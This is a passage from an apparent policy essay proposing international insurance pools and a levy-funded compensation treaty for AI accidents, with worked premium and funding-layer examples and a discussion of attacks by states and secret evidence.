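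A leading state still has reasons to join. The United States belongs to the worldwide nuclear fund, even though its many reactors increase the contribution it must make. In return, American companies that supply reactors abroad get clearer limits on who can sue them and where. AI companies facing foreign lawsuits might one day ask the US government for similar protection.

### Starting without the leaders

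Countries that import AI could start a pool without the United States and China. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose an AI treaty that sets out broad aims, with detailed agreements added later. The safety agreement could begin with a core group of countries and eventually apply to all. Another agreement could deal with compensation.

A club of American allies is also possible. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on 15 November 2026 on protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The declaration shows that the United States will cooperate on AI security with a chosen group, though it is not an insurance agreement. Such a club would leave out most of the poor countries that would be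 least able to pay for the damage from an AI disaster.

Voluntary membership leads to *adverse selection*, in which those most likely to claim are the keenest to join. Suppose that ten states each want $10 million of cover. Five have weak computer security and a 10 per cent chance of a claim each year, while the other five have a 2 per cent chance. Expected claims are then $1 million a year for each weaker state and $200,000 for each safer one, so a single premium would be $600,000 before any markup. The safer states would pay three times their expected claims and might leave, after which the premium would rise to $1 million. Risk-based premiums would keep more of the safer states, but the pool would first need to inspect members' systems.

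This problem is worse with a levy, because the states that would pay the most have the best reason to stay out. In the $10 billion example, the medium-sized state pays $450 million for its 5 per cent of the world's computing power. If those states stayed out and the members together had only 15 per cent of that power, its share would rise to a third, or $3 billion, and it would probably refuse to join too. A fund without the leading states therefore needs to charge for the use of AI rather than for the computers that produce it.

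### Attacks by states and secret evidence

An AI agent that breaks into a power grid by accident can look like a foreign weapon. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that Washington or Beijing could easily assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. The validity of an insurance claim could depend on whether it was deliberate, and this could lead to a long dispute like the one over Merck's losses.

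An emergency pool that pays regardless of the cause would also pay after an attack by a state. But reinsurers might refuse this risk, because one hostile state could attack every member at once. The pool would then have to rely on its own reserve and credit, and set a lower maximum payout for attacks.

Deciding whether a compensation treaty should cover attacks by states is harder. If the treaty excludes them, a developer facing a large claim has a strong incentive to blame a foreign government. If it covers them, other members pay for the attacker's actions, and the attacker could even be a member claiming for its own losses.

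The evidence might be intercepted messages that an intelligence agency refuses to show in court. The treaty could let judges from uninvolved members examine such evidence in private, and require the fund to pay unless the judges find within six months that a state was responsible. A government that withheld its evidence from them could not use it to block a claim. The fund would sometimes pay innocent victims for what was really an attack, but they would not have to resolve a dispute between intelligence agencies to be paid. The treaty would still need to exclude open war, whose costs could exhaust any fund.

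### A small pool for importing states

Twenty small states could set up a pool that pays each of them up to $10 million a year when an essential service stops for a set time. The most it could owe in a year is $200 million, divided like this:

| Claims in the year | Source of the money |
| --- | --- |
| First $40 million | The pool's reserve, which donors would probably have to supply at first |
| Next $100 million | Reinsurance |
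| Last $60 million | A credit line from a development bank, which members repay |

If each state had an independent 5 per cent chance of a full claim, more than four would claim in the same year only about once in 400 years. The reserve would therefore pay for nearly all local accidents, and the other layers are for a shock that hits many states at once.

At $750,000 per member, premiums would raise $15 million a year. Claims would average $10 million a year, and reinsurance at five cents per dollar of cover would take the remaining $5 million, leaving nothing for staff or for rebuilding the reserve. The pool would have to charge more, buy less reinsurance or ask donors to pay part of the premiums.

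If a common shock used the full $60 million credit line, repaying it over ten years at 4 per cent interest would cost each member about $370,000 a year, raising its annual payment by half. Members would have to commit before the accident to repaying the loan, or the safer ones might leave without paying their share.

To limit moral hazard, the pool could require each government to test its backup procedures every year. It could also pay nothing for the first 24 hours of a disruption.

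The pool would leave most losses unpaid. A government whose economy lost $100 million would receive at most a tenth of that, and businesses, injured people and victims of misdirected payments might receive nothing. If a second common shock hit in the same year, the pool would have no money left to pay claims.

### A compensation treaty funded by a levy

A larger treaty could pay victims up to $15 billion for each accident:

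| Damage from one accident | Who pays |
| --- | --- |
| First $500 million | The party running the AI system, through compulsory insurance |
| Next $4.5 billion | The model's developer, from its own assets or more insurance |
| Next $10 billion | An international fund |

The first $5 billion of losses, which the fund does not cover, acts as a deductible. If the developer could not pay its part immediately, the fund could lend it the money. Trout's 2025 paper puts the upper limit of commercial insurance for a developer at about $20 billion, so insurers might eventually cover all of this deductible, although they now sell far less.

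If the leading AI states joined, the fund could use the 90/10 formula. Governments might collect $1 billion in advance through risk-priced fees on their developers and promise to pay the other $9 billion after an accident. These advance fees would give developers a reason to reduce the risk before an accident happened.

Without those states, the fund could charge large business users of AI, much as the oil-spill funds charge companies that receive oil. If businesses in the member states bought $100 billion of AI services a year, a 2 per cent levy would raise $10 billion over five years. The fund could borrow against that income to pay victims sooner. Importing countries would then pay for much of the harm that foreign developers caused, which raises the complaint about private profits again.

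Members could recover some of this by requiring any company that sells them AI services to prove it is insured, as governments already do with oil tankers. It would be harder to collect the next $4.5 billion from a foreign developer with few assets in their countries. If the members made up a large enough market, they could threaten to exclude a developer that refused to pay, though a few small islands could not do this convincingly.

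If an accident caused $100 billion of damage, the treaty would leave $85 billion unpaid even if every layer paid in full. The fund would pay nothing to victims in countries that had not joined, or to people who could not connect their losses to an AI system. People with valid claims might wait years for payment.
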